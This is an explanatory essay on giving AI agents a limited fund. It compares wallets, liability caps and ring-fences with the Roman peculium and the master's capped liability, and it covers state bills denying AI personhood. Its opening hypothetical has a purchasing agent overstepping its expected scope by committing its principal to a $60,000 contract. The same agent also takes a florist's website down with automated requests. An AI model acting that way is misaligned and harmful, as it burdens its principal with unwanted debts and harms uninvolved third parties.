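# Giving AI agents a limited fund: the Roman peculium, liability caps and agent payment design

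## Giving an AI agent money to spend: the terms and the problem

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. People and firms now let AI agents spend money and make contracts for them, often from an account or wallet that holds a fixed sum. Roman masters did something comparable when they let slaves manage a fund called the peculium. The master still owned the fund, and people who had dealt with the slave could sue the master, in some cases only up to the fund's value. The comparison goes back at least to *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers. In it, Andrew Katz proposed a registered fund of the same kind for trading software. A wallet alone solves less than it seems to, and whether such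 a fund would help depends on the problem it is meant to solve.

### A $10,000 wallet and a $60,000 contract

Suppose a small food company gives a purchasing agent a wallet holding $10,000. The company is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for and whose money it spends. Its managers expect the agent to restock labels and tape. Instead, the agent finds a printer with a good unit price and orders $60,000 worth of cartons bearing the company's logo. It accepts the printer's terms, which make the whole bill due thirty days after delivery. The printer is the counterparty, meaning whoever contracts with the principal through the agent. When the bill comes due, the agent tries to pay from the wallet, and the payment fails.

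The spending limit caused that failure. A spending limit caps what the agent is able or permitted to pay out, and this one prevented more than $10,000 from leaving the wallet. But a contract is a promise to pay, and the agent didn't need any money to make that promise.

The printer now has a contract claim, a demand that rests on a promise. If the promise binds the company, which is not certain when software made it, the company owes $60,000. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014) gives the general rule that a person's property backs her promises unless the contract says otherwise. A creditor who wins in court can seize enough of that property to satisfy the judgment, and here it includes the company's main bank account, its vans and its stock. The wallet limits how much of the company's money the agent can access, but it doesn't limit how much the printer can collect.

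The managers probably thought they had a liability cap, which limits what others can recover from the principal, whatever the agent has promised or done. If liability were capped at the value of the wallet, the printer would collect $10,000 and bear the other $50,000 itself. But loading a wallet does not create a cap, which requires the printer's agreement or a rule of law.

A ring-fence separates the assets given to the agent from the principal's other assets, so that creditors have different rights to each. It matters only when the principal can't pay all its debts. Suppose the food company fails with $10,000 in the wallet and $90,000 of other property, owing $60,000 to the printer and $140,000 to an unsecured bank. The usual rule in bankruptcy pays every creditor the same fraction of its claim. With $100,000 of assets and $200,000 of debts, each creditor would get fifty cents on the dollar,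 and the bank would share in the wallet as well as the other property. A ring-fence in its simplest form would give the printer first claim on the wallet, then let it share the other assets with the bank for whatever it is still owed.

| What the company has set up | Printer receives if the company is solvent | Printer receives if it is insolvent | Bank receives if it is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
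| Wallet with a spending limit only | $60,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Wallet and ring-fence | $60,000 | $33,684 | $66,316 |
| Wallet and liability cap | $10,000 | $6,667 | $93,333 |
| Wallet, ring-fence and liability cap | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The figures are invented and assume that a capped claim shares in the bankruptcy like any other, but they illustrate how differently the ring-fence and the cap work. The ring-fence makes no difference while the company can pay everyone, and even in the bankruptcy it shifts less than $4,000 between creditors. The cap costs the printer $50,000 even when the company could easily have paid. A cap without a ring-fence leaves the printer with less than the wallet holds, because part of the money meant to back the agent goes to the bank. Hansmann and colleagues describe people who dealt with a slave-run business in Rome as being in roughly this position.

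Their terms recur in the literature. "Asset partitioning" is the general practice of assigning separate pools of assets to separate groups of creditors. "Entity shielding" is a rule that gives a business's creditors first claim on the business's assets. "Owner shielding" is a rule that protects the owner's other property from the business's creditors. Its strong form is limited liability, which gives those creditors no claim on that property at all. Most modern company law provides both kinds of shielding together, which may be why people tend to assume that one brings the other.

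The food company cannot create a ring-fence by writing "agent's funds" in its ledger, and in practice it could not create one by private agreement either. Every other creditor, past and future, would have to agree to be paid from the wallet only after the agent's counterparties. A company close to failure would have a strong incentive to leave that clause out of its next loan, and the printer would have no good way of checking. Hansmann and colleagues conclude that only a legal rule that binds people who never signed anything can create the ring-fence. A cap is easier to create by contract because the printer, who loses by it, is a party to the contract and can be asked to agree.

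Anyone who controls both sides of a partition also has an incentive to move money across it. The food company could empty the wallet the evening before the printer sues. A proposal to cap liability at the value of a fund therefore needs to specify the date of valuation and what happens to money withdrawn shortly before it.

The printer chose to deal with the agent and could have asked how much money was available to pay its debts. Other people the agent harms get no such chance. Suppose the same agent, while looking for prices, sends so many automated requests to a florist's website that the site goes down for a day. The florist's claim for lost sales would be in tort, the law of wrongful harm, which does not depend on any promise. The claim may or may not succeed, but the florist has agreed to nothing, so no clause in the carton contract can limit what it recovers. Arguments for a cap that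 rest on the counterparty's consent therefore do not apply to the florist.

### An agent that can neither own nor owe

One solution would be to treat the wallet as the agent's own property and let the printer sue the agent. The agent would then need legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Adults and companies have it. If a company had ordered the cartons on its own account, the printer would sue the company, and the shareholders would ordinarily lose no more than they had invested.

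An AI agent has no such capacity. Katz wrote in 2008 that software agents are things that have no rights or duties and cannot sue or be sued, and that is still their legal position. The $10,000 therefore belongs to the food company, even if the account has the agent's name on it. A judgment against the agent would bind no legal person and give the printer nothing to seize.

Several American states have legislated to keep it so. Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which calls such laws premature. Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March 2026, and by June bills were pending in five more states. One of these, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them "any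 form of legal personhood", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. On its face, that wording would also rule out a narrow status that allowed an agent to own a fund and nothing more.

Of the proposed laws, a Missouri bill applies most directly to the agent's wallet. Didonna (2026) reported in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that Senate Bill 859 would bar AI from holding title to any property, including digital assets, and would declare AI systems incapable of bearing fault or liability. It would also bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. Under such a law, the agent could not own the $10,000, owe the $60,000, or hold office in a company formed to do both.

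The Ohio bill puts sentience and personhood in one sentence, but an entity can have legal personhood without being sentient. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that companies own property and pay fines without being conscious. It also argues that an agent with assets of its own to lose might have a reason to obey the law. That is a guess about how such systems would behave, and the article concedes that the overall effect is unclear. The legal half of the argument is better supported, because legal systems grant or withhold personality. Hansmann and colleagues make the same observation about human beings, who can own property and make contracts only where the law recognises that they can. They give Rome as an example of a society that mostly did not recognise this.

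### The Roman household and the praetor

Roman law treated the household as the basic owner of property, but formally everything belonged to its head, the paterfamilias, who was the oldest living man in the male line. The household included his children, his slaves, and his grown sons' families, though a wife's property usually stayed outside it. Gaius explains in *Gai Institutiones* that whatever a slave acquired went to the owner, and the rule for children in their father's power was much the same. A man of forty with children could own almost nothing because his father was still alive.

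These people nevertheless did a great deal of Rome's business. Slaves kept shops, ran banks, managed estates and commanded ships. Upper-class Romans thought trade demeaning, and many of the slaves Roman armies captured came from places, especially Greece, where people knew commerce and despised it less. After the second century BC, conquest brought large numbers of slaves to Italy, and household heads increasingly handed their dealings over to them.

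The old civil law handled this badly. If a slave bought grain on credit, the grain immediately belonged to the master. The dealer could not sue the slave, who had no legal personality, or the master, who had made no promise. Masters could therefore gain from their slaves' contracts without being liable for the debts. A master was liable for a slave's wrongs, such as theft, and had to pay or hand the slave over, but an unpaid bill did not count as such a wrong. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) argues that the arrangement could not last, because outsiders grew reluctant to deal with other people's slaves. The rule was also bad for masters once they wanted their slaves to get credit.

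The praetor, the magistrate in charge of litigation, supplied the remedy. According to Justinian's *The Digest or Pandects* (in the 1932 translation), the Romans created the office because distant wars had called the consuls away, leaving nobody to administer justice in the city. They later added a second praetor for cases among foreigners. The praetors announced in an edict what law they would apply, so that citizens could prepare. A praetor decided which lawsuits to allow, though he did not pass statutes. The jurist Papinian described the resulting law as aiding, supplementing or amending the civil law for the public good.

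The praetors issued edicts that let the grain dealer sue the master on the slave's contract, without changing the slave's status. Heine and Quintavalla count six such claims, three for the whole debt and three with some limit. A creditor's choice among them depended on what the master had ordered, known about or gained, and only one part of the scheme depended on the size of the peculium. Modern writers who want to copy the fund sometimes leave out the rest of the scheme.

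These rules survive mainly in three law books. Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, gives the clearest short account of the claims in his textbook for students, the Institutes, which English readers can also find in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*. The other two books date from the sixth century, when the emperor Justinian had the law collected and organized. The Digest is a huge anthology of extracts from earlier jurists, most of whom had died some three centuries before. *The Institutes of Justinian* is an introductory textbook that the emperor commissioned from three lawyers, and it follows Gaius closely on this subject. Justinian's compilers cut and altered what they collected, so a rule in the Digest may not read as its author wrote it. All three books record which claims existed, but they are much poorer evidence of how often a grain dealer brought one or how much he collected.

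The rules served a system of human bondage. Gaius describes the master's power over a slave as one of life and death. He mentions as recent improvements that an owner who killed his own slave now faced punishment and that an owner guilty of intolerable cruelty had to sell his slaves. The jurists did not think slavery was natural, and Ulpian writes in the Digest that by natural law everyone was born free. But they kept refining the law of slave-run business. The legal claims protected creditors and masters from each other, and treated the slave whose work earned the money as part of the property.

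Heine and Quintavalla therefore look to Rome for a way of dividing risk between an owner and an outsider, and deny that it offers a blueprint. A slave was a person who could think and feel, and who could do a far wider range of things than any software they had in view. The slave's humanity mattered in practice even to the division of risk, because a master could promise freedom to a slave who made the fund grow by an agreed amount, which gave the slave a strong reason to look after it. Katz found it difficult to see how such incentives could apply to software.

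The printer and the grain dealer are still in much the same position. Each has dealt with someone, or something, that cannot own or owe but acts for a principal who can do both. Each needs to know which assets are available to meet claims from the agent's dealings, and when a claimant can also collect from the principal's other assets.

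## The Roman fund: what counted as a peculium

A grain dealer who had sold to a slave on credit could sometimes recover no more from the master than the value of the slave's fund, so the fund's contents mattered to creditors. The standard definition comes from Tubero, a jurist of the late Republic, whom Ulpian quotes more than two centuries later in a passage preserved in Justinian's Digest. A peculium is what a slave keeps separate from the master's accounts, with the master's permission, less anything the slave owes the master. Later jurists refined nearly every part of this definition, and most of their discussion is in book 15, title 1 of the Digest.

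### Whose accounts made the fund

Pomponius held that the fund was what the master had set aside in his own accounts. Suppose that Stichus, a name the jurists often use for a slave in their examples, runs his master's bakery and keeps a ledger of what he regards as his. Recording something in that ledger does not make it part of the fund. Since the master could enlarge the fund, shrink it or take it away, only what he had done to set it up mattered.

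A master could not enlarge the fund by bookkeeping alone. If he wrote down that he owed his slave Stichus fifty gold coins, without having borrowed or bought anything, the fund did not grow. Pomponius wrote that it had to grow through real dealings, not words. Atanasov (2020), in *The Role of Master's Will and Causa Peculiaris*, explains the rule as a protection for creditors, because an invented debt would make a slave look solvent when there was nothing to pay them with. But if Stichus owed the master money, the master could cancel that debt simply by deciding to.

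Paul added that the master had to hand the property over. A mule that the master wanted in the fund joined it only on delivery or, if Stichus already had the animal, when the master began to treat it as delivered. Mazzoleni (2021), in *Brevi note in tema di administratio peculii*, links this requirement to the fund's role as the capital of the business and the security for those who dealt with it. The property itself had to be set apart, because nobody could inspect the master's intentions. But Paul also held that property left the fund as soon as the master no longer wanted it there. A supplier who saw the mule in the bakery yard therefore had some evidence that it had once been in the fund, but weaker evidence that it was still there.

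### What the fund could contain

Ulpian derived the word peculium from a phrase for a small sum of money, but the fund could include land, livestock and other slaves. The jurists' rulings on particular items show what counted as part of it.

| Item | In the fund? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Goods or land the master handed over | Yes | Ulpian allowed property of every kind |
| Money that outsiders owed the slave | Yes | Ulpian counted claims as well as things |
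| An inheritance or legacy left to the slave | Yes | Labeo, whom Ulpian follows |
| Money the master really owed the slave | Yes | Ulpian, unless the master intended otherwise |
| Clothes for the slave's permanent and exclusive use | Yes | Pomponius |
| Clothes lent for waiting at table | No | Pomponius |
| Tunics the master had to provide anyway | No | Marcian, reporting older jurists |
| Coins an outsider had deposited for safekeeping | No | Africanus, because the outsider still owned them |
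| Compensation for damage the master did to the slave | No | Ulpian |
| Things the slave stole from the master | No | Pomponius |

Stolen goods were not part of the peculium because the master had not agreed to the slave's having them. Otherwise, as Pomponius pointed out, a slave could add to his fund by robbing his master. The master did not have to know about every item, though. Ulpian thought a general idea of the contents was enough, and Pomponius also counted things the slave had acquired without the master's knowledge, provided the master would have allowed them. Tips that a slave saved in a jar and never mentioned probably counted, but a silver cup he had taken from the master's cupboard did not. The test is awkward because it depends on what a master would have thought about something he had never heard of, and a master facing a lawsuit had a reason to say he would have objected.

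In strict law, debts between master and slave did not exist. Ulpian concedes that a slave can neither owe nor be owed anything, and that jurists who speak of a slave's debts are misusing the word to describe a fact. These debts still changed the size of the fund. If Stichus spent bakery money on the master's business and the master was content to remain his debtor, that sum counted as part of the fund. Anything Stichus owed the master reduced the fund.

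A fund could therefore be worth nothing while the oven and the mule were still there. Suppose its contents are worth eighty gold coins and Stichus owes the master a hundred. A creditor who sues at this point has no value to claim against. Pomponius nevertheless held that the property remained peculium, so the word covered both a collection of things and their net value. If the master forgives sixty of the hundred, or someone else pays that much for Stichus, the fund is worth forty without a new grant from the master. Pomponius's solution is sensible, but it let the master restore the fund's value whenever he chose to forgive enough of the debt.

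### Slaves inside a slave's fund

A slave who was part of another slave's fund, called a vicarius or sub-slave, could have a fund of his own. Labeo objected that Tubero's definition left out such funds, since the master had given permission only to the slave above. Celsus replied that by granting a fund to a slave, a master also grants one to each of that slave's sub-slaves.

The layers mattered when somebody in the chain owed the master money. According to Proculus and Atilicinus, whom Ulpian cites, the master could also deduct what Stichus owed him from the sub-slaves' funds, because these were part of Stichus's fund. But he could deduct a sub-slave's debt only from that sub-slave's own fund. Africanus gave an example in which Stichus has a sub-slave, Pamphilus, who is worth ten gold coins and owes the master five. The master cannot deduct the five from Pamphilus's value, because nobody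 can be part of his own fund, so Stichus's fund still includes Pamphilus at the full ten. If Pamphilus has no fund from which to take the five, the master bears the loss, as he would after lending to any other slave without a fund.

### Granted, or merely not forbidden

Tubero's definition requires the master's permission, and the jurists disagreed about what counted as permission. Some held that a slave had no fund unless the master had granted one. Ulpian thought it enough that the master had not forbidden it. Ignazio Buti, a modern historian of Roman law whom Mazzoleni discusses, sees Ulpian's view as the end of a gradual shift from requiring a formal grant to accepting the master's tolerance. Mazzoleni doubts that the difference mattered much, because the goods had to be physically separate on either view.

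Whether a fund required a grant or only the owner's tolerance did matter when an owner was incapable of granting anything. A child under guardianship or an insane person could not set up a fund, though an existing one survived the owner's madness. Suppose a widow and a seven-year-old boy jointly own the slave Stichus, and only the widow has ever set anything aside for him. If a fund requires a grant, Stichus has one in relation to the widow but not the boy. Marcellus accepted that this could happen, on the theory that a grant was necessary. If tolerance is enough, Stichus could apparently have a fund in relation to both, as long as nobody had taken away what he held on the boy's side.

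The answer would matter to a creditor because, where both owners had funds with the slave, Gaius allowed the creditor to sue either owner and have both funds counted. If the boy had none, only the widow's would count. Each fund belonged to the relationship between a slave and a particular owner, so one slave could have two. Ulpian discusses a slave who came to a husband as part of a dowry and had two funds, one in which the husband had an interest and one in which the wife did.

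Tolerance also requires an existing arrangement for the master to tolerate. Atanasov asks what happened when an outsider gave property to a slave whose master had never set up a fund, and concludes that the texts allow no definite answer.

### The power to pay

A slave who had a fund could not necessarily spend it. He could make enforceable contracts, but the coins belonged to his master, and handing over someone else's property does not ordinarily make the recipient its owner. To transfer ownership, the slave needed what the jurists called free administration, the power to dispose of the fund's assets. Ulpian writes that the master had to grant this power expressly, although he could allow the fund itself just by tolerating it. According to Paul, a master who granted the power permitted in general what he would have been willing to permit case by case. The power lapsed if the slave ran away,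 if someone stole him, or if nobody knew whether he was alive.

*Vybrané aspekty správy pekúlia v klasickom a justiniánskom rímskom práve* (Brtko, 2021) collects the transactions for which the Digest requires this power, including selling and pledging property from the fund, lending money, replacing an old debt with a new one and settling a claim. The power did not cover gifts, even for a slave with the fullest powers.

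On Buti's account, the master could keep control because free administration required a separate grant. If the flour merchant could not take valid payment from Stichus, he had to sue the master, who would subtract what Stichus owed the master before paying anyone. A master who had granted free administration gave up that deduction each time the slave paid a bill.

A master could sometimes recover money his slave had already paid out. The jurist Julian considered a slave who guaranteed another person's debt without his master's knowledge, and then paid it. If the guarantee concerned the fund's business and the money came from the fund, the payment stood. If the guarantee had nothing to do with the fund, the master could recover an equal sum, even if the slave had paid from the fund. If the slave had paid with the master's other money, the master could claim the coins themselves as his property.

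It is uncertain whether the jurists of Ulpian's time required an express grant. Giannetto Longo argued in 1928 that for them a fund carried the power to spend it, and that Justinian's compilers added the requirement to the older texts. He pointed to an abrupt change of subject in the passage from Ulpian, and to a Latin adverb that he thought was too late for Ulpian. Mazzoleni finds this persuasive, mainly because nobody would have sold to a slave who could not pay. That argument isn't decisive, since a master who wanted his slave to trade could have granted the fund and the power to spend it on the same day. Brtko also agrees with Longo, and reconstructs several passages in which the compilers, on this theory, replaced "peculium" with "administration of the peculium". His reconstructions add little independent support because they rely heavily on older scholars' lists of suspected alterations,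 including Longo's work. Mazzoleni himself cites another historian, Maria Miceli, who thinks too few texts survive to settle the matter.

### What the slave stood to gain

A slave could not use the fund for his personal benefit, and when he died it went back to the master, as Hansmann and colleagues note. But he could earn his freedom by making the fund grow, and he could sometimes buy his freedom outright. The Digest treats such purchases as familiar. Papinian discusses a slave who borrowed money from a man named Titius and used it to buy his freedom from someone who wrongly, but in good faith, believed he was the slave's owner. Buying freedom with money from the fund was legally odd, because the master already owned that money.

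Some scholars infer from a rule in the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, that slaves already had funds when the code was written. The rule covered a slave whose master's will freed him on condition that he paid the heir ten thousand. If the heir sold him, the slave could still gain his freedom by paying the buyer. Mazzoleni reports that other scholars date the institution later.

Paul held that a freed slave kept his peculium unless the master took it away, but could not sue the fund's debtors until the master had transferred those claims to him. If a will gave a slave both his freedom and his fund, he received everything the fund had gained up to the moment he became free. If the will left the fund to an outsider, the outsider was more likely to get the lambs and the children of enslaved women than what the slave had earned by his own work after the master's death. Atanasov takes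 this as a sign that the jurists saw a slave as more closely tied to his own earnings than to the master's capital. This tie gave him little protection while he was still a slave, because the master could take back the whole fund, including his savings.

### How well the fence held

The same power threatened the creditors, since the master could withdraw assets without telling anyone. The praetor therefore treated anything the master had removed in bad faith as still part of the fund. Ulpian's examples include a master who moved the fund elsewhere because he expected a lawsuit, and one who let the slave entangle the fund's affairs to the creditors' harm. Paying another creditor did not count as bad faith. Because the remedy depended on the master's motive, an honest withdrawal left less for the creditors.

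The creditors' position was probably weaker still if the property had gone to an outsider. Fercia (2024), in *'Libera administratio peculii' e 'fraus creditorum'*, examines a passage from Marcellus about a son who, with his father's agreement, disposed of fund property to defraud its creditors. He concludes that the prevailing view left the creditors with their claims against the father. If he is right, they could not have the transfer undone.

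Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the fund contained. The jurists mention no public register of the kind that Katz proposed for trading software. In a chapter of *New Frontiers* (ed. du Plessis, 2013), Jean-Jacques Aubert suggests that only the slave may have known precisely what was there. The master might have a rough idea, but outsiders depended on inventories and account books, which might not exist, be up to date or make sense to them. Ulpian writes that people who contracted with a slave looked to his whole fund, wherever it was, as if it were a free man's estate. If they did, they were relying on a fund they could not easily check.

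It is also unclear whether the fund was safe from the master's own creditors. Hansmann and colleagues think those creditors probably shared in it equally with the fund's creditors, though they call the sources unclear. They find firm evidence that the fund's creditors had priority in only one case, a special fund introduced under Augustus for what a son earned as a soldier. Mazzoleni, by contrast, treats the ordinary fund's assets as reserved for its own creditors. He infers this from the lawsuits against the master, but a cap on the master's liability does not by itself stop his other creditors from claiming the fund's assets.

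## The capped claim against the master

In 222 a man named Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could legally claim more from the slave's owner than the value of the slave's peculium. The owner maintained that he was liable only up to that amount. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve reads the question as one about limited liability, which is central to modern business law.

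The owner was relying on the limit in the actio de peculio, the claim against a master on his slave's contract. Callistus might still have collected more through a companion claim, the actio de in rem verso, which covered whatever the slave's contract had added to the master's own property, regardless of the size of the fund.

### Who could sue, and over what

The praetor's edict gave the claim to anyone who had done business with a person in someone else's power, and the jurists in Justinian's Digest interpreted it broadly. They allowed suits on the contracts of slave women, and Gaius mentions seamstresses and weavers. The owner could be a woman or a child. If the owner was insane, the creditor sued the person who looked after his property. The claim also covered contracts made with a dead man's slave before an heir had accepted the estate.

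Most claimants had sold something to the slave, lent him money or left goods with him. Wrongs such as theft came under different rules, but if a slave stole something and his master ended up richer, the victim could use the claim on the peculium to recover the master's gain. Labeo thought it most unjust that a master should profit from his slave's theft without having to answer for it.

A master could not escape the claim by telling people not to do business with the slave. Paul discusses a shop with a notice forbidding any business with the slave Januarius. The notice protected the master from the uncapped claim on a shop manager's contracts, but anyone who ignored it could still sue him up to the value of the fund. *The Slave as Man (cont.). Commercial Relations. Peculium (cont.). Liabilities* (2010), a chapter of W. W. Buckland's study of Roman slave law, explains that this liability required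 only that a fund exist, whatever the master wished. To end it, he therefore had to take the fund away in good faith.

Guarantees were harder to judge, because a slave who guaranteed a stranger's debt put the fund at risk without getting anything in return. Ulpian, following Celsus, asked why the slave had given the guarantee. If the baker Stichus guarantees his flour merchant's debt to a miller so that deliveries continue, the guarantee concerns the bakery, and the miller can sue Stichus's master up to the value of the fund. If Stichus guarantees a friend's rent as a favour, the landlord has no claim on the fund. Sabinus also accepted guarantees that served the master's own business.

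The jurists treated sons differently. A father was liable up to the value of the fund on any guarantee his son gave, whatever the reason for it. The creditor could also sue the son for the whole debt, even if the father had taken the fund away. Nobody could sue Stichus, so a landlord who accepted his guarantee needed to know what it was for.

### A limit written into the lawsuit

A Roman lawsuit began before the praetor, who approved a set of written instructions, called a formula, for a private judge. Gaius describes its parts in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. One part stated the claim. Under another, the condemnatio, the judge had to order payment if the plaintiff proved the claim and dismiss it otherwise. The condemnatio could set a maximum, and a judge who exceeded it became liable himself.

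The words *dumtaxat de peculio* ("only as far as the fund goes") limited the claim on the peculium. They probably stood in the condemnatio, according to *The Slave as Man (cont.). Commercial Relations. Peculium (cont.). Liabilities*. Gaius's sample formula caps the award at ten thousand sesterces, but *dumtaxat de peculio* gave no figure, so the judge had to work one out.

If the words did appear there, their position helped creditors. A plaintiff who overstated the debt in the statement of claim lost his whole case. But if Stichus owed a moneylender seventy gold coins, the moneylender could safely claim all seventy without knowing what the fund held, because the limit affected only the award. So Ulpian writes that such a claim is properly stated even when the fund is empty.

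Proving what the fund held was difficult. Gaius thought that no creditor who could bring an uncapped claim would be foolish enough to bring a capped one, because he would then have to prove that a fund existed and was large enough to pay him. Jean-Jacques Aubert, in du Plessis's collection, argues that judges could hardly apply the capped claims without sophisticated day-to-day accounts, which no law seems to have required anyone to keep. He suspects that the claim on the peculium was marginal in practice, despite the attention the jurists gave it. He infers this from the difficulty of using the claim, since no record shows how often creditors tried.

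### The day of valuation

A bakery's assets might be worth 100 when the moneylender makes his loan, 30 when he sues and 80 when the judge decides. Aubert notes that the jurists say little about which date counted, but their rulings mostly point to the day of judgment. Proculus and Pegasus allowed a creditor to sue on an empty fund if it held something by judgment. Ulpian agreed, and wrote in another passage that the judge should look at the fund's present state, including any gains and losses.

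The creditor therefore bore the risk of an honest loss during the lawsuit. If the bakery's mule died the week before judgment, he recovered less. If it died the week after, the loss didn't affect his claim, because the judge had already ordered the master to pay a fixed sum, which the creditor could collect from the master's other property.

A few events changed the date for valuing the fund. If Stichus died during the case, the judge counted what he had held at his death. If the master sold him during the case, Labeo held that the judge should also count what Stichus had acquired under the buyer's ownership, because the master had brought this on himself by selling.

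The cap limited what a creditor could collect on a given day but did not cancel the unpaid balance, so he could sue again for the rest if the fund later grew. He could not make the master give security for that future growth. Paul contrasts this with a lawsuit between partners, where the court could require such security because a partner owed the whole amount.

These rules gave a master a reason to prefer a trial when business was bad. Papinian considered a father who hid from a creditor while his son's fund was empty. A creditor could ordinarily ask to take possession of the property of a debtor who hid to cheat him, but Papinian did not allow this here, because the father would have won had he appeared. The creditor had to wait until the fund had something in it.

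### What the judge subtracted and added back

The judge started with the assets in the fund, including money that outsiders owed the slave. Scaevola did not think the master should have to pay the face value of those debts, because collecting them took time and might fail. The master could instead give the creditor the right to collect them.

The judge then subtracted what the slave owed the master. Ulpian justified this by presuming that the master had sued his slave before anyone else did, although no master could actually bring such a lawsuit. Servius, a jurist of Cicero's time, extended the deduction to debts owed to others in the master's power, such as his son. Ulpian extended it again to debts owed to people whose property the master managed, including children under his guardianship.

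The jurists argued over which debts the master could deduct. If Stichus had stolen from his master, the judge deducted the loss but not the penalty that a victim could have claimed if the thief had been someone else's slave. If Stichus had injured himself, the master could deduct the cost of treatment but not the fall in the slave's market value, since Ulpian held that even slaves had a natural right to harm their own bodies. The master could also deduct any compensation he had paid to the victim of a wrong by Stichus.

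A harder case was a debt that the master had guaranteed for Stichus but had not yet had to pay. Julian let the master deduct it immediately. Marcellus preferred to give the money to the creditor suing the master, who could earn interest on it in the meantime but had to promise to return it if the master later had to pay under the guarantee. The master could not deduct a debt if he had another way to recover it.

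Finally, the judge added back anything the master had removed in bad faith, whether before or after the lawsuit began. A master who had compensated for the removal in one creditor's case did not have to do so again in the next. Paul added that a master should not have to pay if the slave owed him at least as much as he had taken, because the judge would have deducted that amount anyway.

### Two creditors and one fund

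Suppose Stichus's bakery has assets worth 100 gold coins and he owes his master 40. He also owes 50 to a flour merchant, A, and 70 to a moneylender, B. After deducting the 40 owed to the master, the fund is worth 60. If A gets judgment first, A takes 50 and B takes the remaining 10. If B gets judgment first, B takes all 60 and A gets nothing.

According to Gaius, the creditor who first obtained a judgment had priority, even if another had started his case earlier. This was unusual, because Roman bankruptcy generally paid creditors in proportion to their claims, as Hansmann and colleagues note. Another lawsuit that the praetor allowed did divide assets proportionally, but only the stock of a trade that the master knew about.

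The master does not gain by deducting his 40 in both A's case and B's. If he pays A with 50 from the bakery, its assets fall to 50, and subtracting the 40 leaves 10 for B. If he pays A out of his own pocket, the assets stay at 100, but Stichus now owes him 90, which again leaves 10. Julian allowed a master to deduct the same debt again in a later case unless he had already taken the money out of the fund. If Stichus's master had taken his 40 before either trial, the assets would be 60 with nothing to deduct, and A and B would receive the same amounts.

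Some creditors had priority even over a creditor who had won his case first. Paul gives this priority to a child whose guardian turned out to be a slave, and to a claim for a dowry that a son had received. If an ordinary creditor was about to collect first, the judge could postpone his case or make him promise to hand over the money if the privileged creditor sued later. The master's deduction still came before the child's claim.

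For everybody else, the rule rewarded speed. If A heard that the bakery was in difficulty, he had good reason to sue at once rather than give Stichus time to recover, and no reason to warn B. The master could also settle with A before B's case reached judgment and leave B with 10, since paying a genuine creditor did not count as bad faith.

Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, argue that conflicts among creditors, and between creditors and the business, made it harder for slave-run businesses to borrow. They think this helped keep those businesses small, although the praetor's remedies eased the problem considerably. The surviving evidence points mostly to small and medium-sized businesses, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a business might stay small for many other reasons.

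### The year after the slave had gone

While Stichus remained in his master's power, creditors could sue on the fund at any time. If Stichus died, or his master sold or freed him, they had one year to sue. Ulpian says that any of these events ended the fund, so a year's extension was enough. The year began only when the creditor could first have sued. If Stichus had promised to pay B once a certain ship arrived, and his master freed him while it was still at sea, B's year began when the ship arrived.

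The fund continued to change in value after it had legally ended. Pomponius added the lambs born to its flocks during the year and subtracted the animals that died. The judge still added back anything the master had removed in bad faith, so a master could not simply free Stichus and keep the bakery.

After a master sold a slave, creditors could sue either the seller or the buyer, but not both at once. A creditor who recovered too little from one could then sue the other for the rest. A seller who had handed over the fund along with the slave was no longer liable, even within the year. Neratius reasoned that the price the seller received for the slave was not peculium. But if the buyer had paid separately for the fund, Javolenus treated the seller as still holding it, and creditors could claim against that money.

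Wills caused more trouble. Suppose the master's will freed Stichus and left him the bakery. Ulpian thought that creditors could not sue Stichus, although he now had everything they had relied on. Caecilius held the heir liable for having given the fund away. Pegasus wanted the heir to demand security from the recipient before handing over the fund. A careful heir would have done this anyway, since he might otherwise have to pay the debts of a business he had owned for a few days at most.

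### What the master had gained

The claim for the master's gain, the actio de in rem verso, mattered most when the fund was too small or no longer existed. It had no one-year limit, and it survived even if the master had withdrawn the fund honestly. A creditor had to show that the slave had used the borrowed money or goods for the master's affairs. Under Ulpian's general test, the creditor could claim an expense from the master if a free man managing someone else's business could have reclaimed the same expense from that person.

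*The Institutes*, Justinian's student textbook (translated by Scott, 1932), lists repairing a dilapidated house, buying grain for the household and paying the master's creditors among the expenses that passed this test. The master did not have to end up richer, so he bore the risk of a sensible expense that went wrong. Ulpian allowed the claim when a slave had propped up a building that later collapsed, or had stored grain for the household in a granary that then burned down.

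Decoration did not meet the test unless the master had agreed to it. If Stichus used borrowed money to cover his master's walls with stucco, the lender could not make the master pay for it. The master only had to let the lender remove the stucco, if this did not damage the house. Ulpian feared that a master who had to pay might be forced to sell the house to cover an improvement he had never wanted.

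The price a slave agreed to pay raised a similar difficulty. Pomponius made the master liable for the whole agreed price of necessary goods, but only up to the true value of unnecessary ones. Gaius set a stricter limit for land, making the master liable for the price or the land's value, whichever was lower.

A lender also took the risk that the slave was lying. If Stichus borrowed money for his master's roof and spent it on himself, the lender could not sue the master for a gain, even if Stichus had always used such loans honestly before. Ulpian thought the lender should have checked where the money went. This was a demanding rule, since the lender would have had to trace the money inside another man's household.

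Creditors claimed against both the fund and the master's gain in a single lawsuit with two possible awards. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, pays 5,000 of it to his master's creditor and spends the other 5,000 elsewhere. The master owes the first 5,000 in full, and the rest only up to the value of the fund. The judge had to look for a gain first, and valued the fund only if the gain did not cover the whole debt.

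The same benefit could appear in both parts of the calculation. When a slave spent money on his master's affairs, the master might owe that sum to the fund, where it counted as an asset. Julian held that if another creditor had already won a judgment that included this sum, and the master had paid it, the lender whose money had produced the benefit could no longer claim it. If the master had not yet paid, the lender's claim survived.

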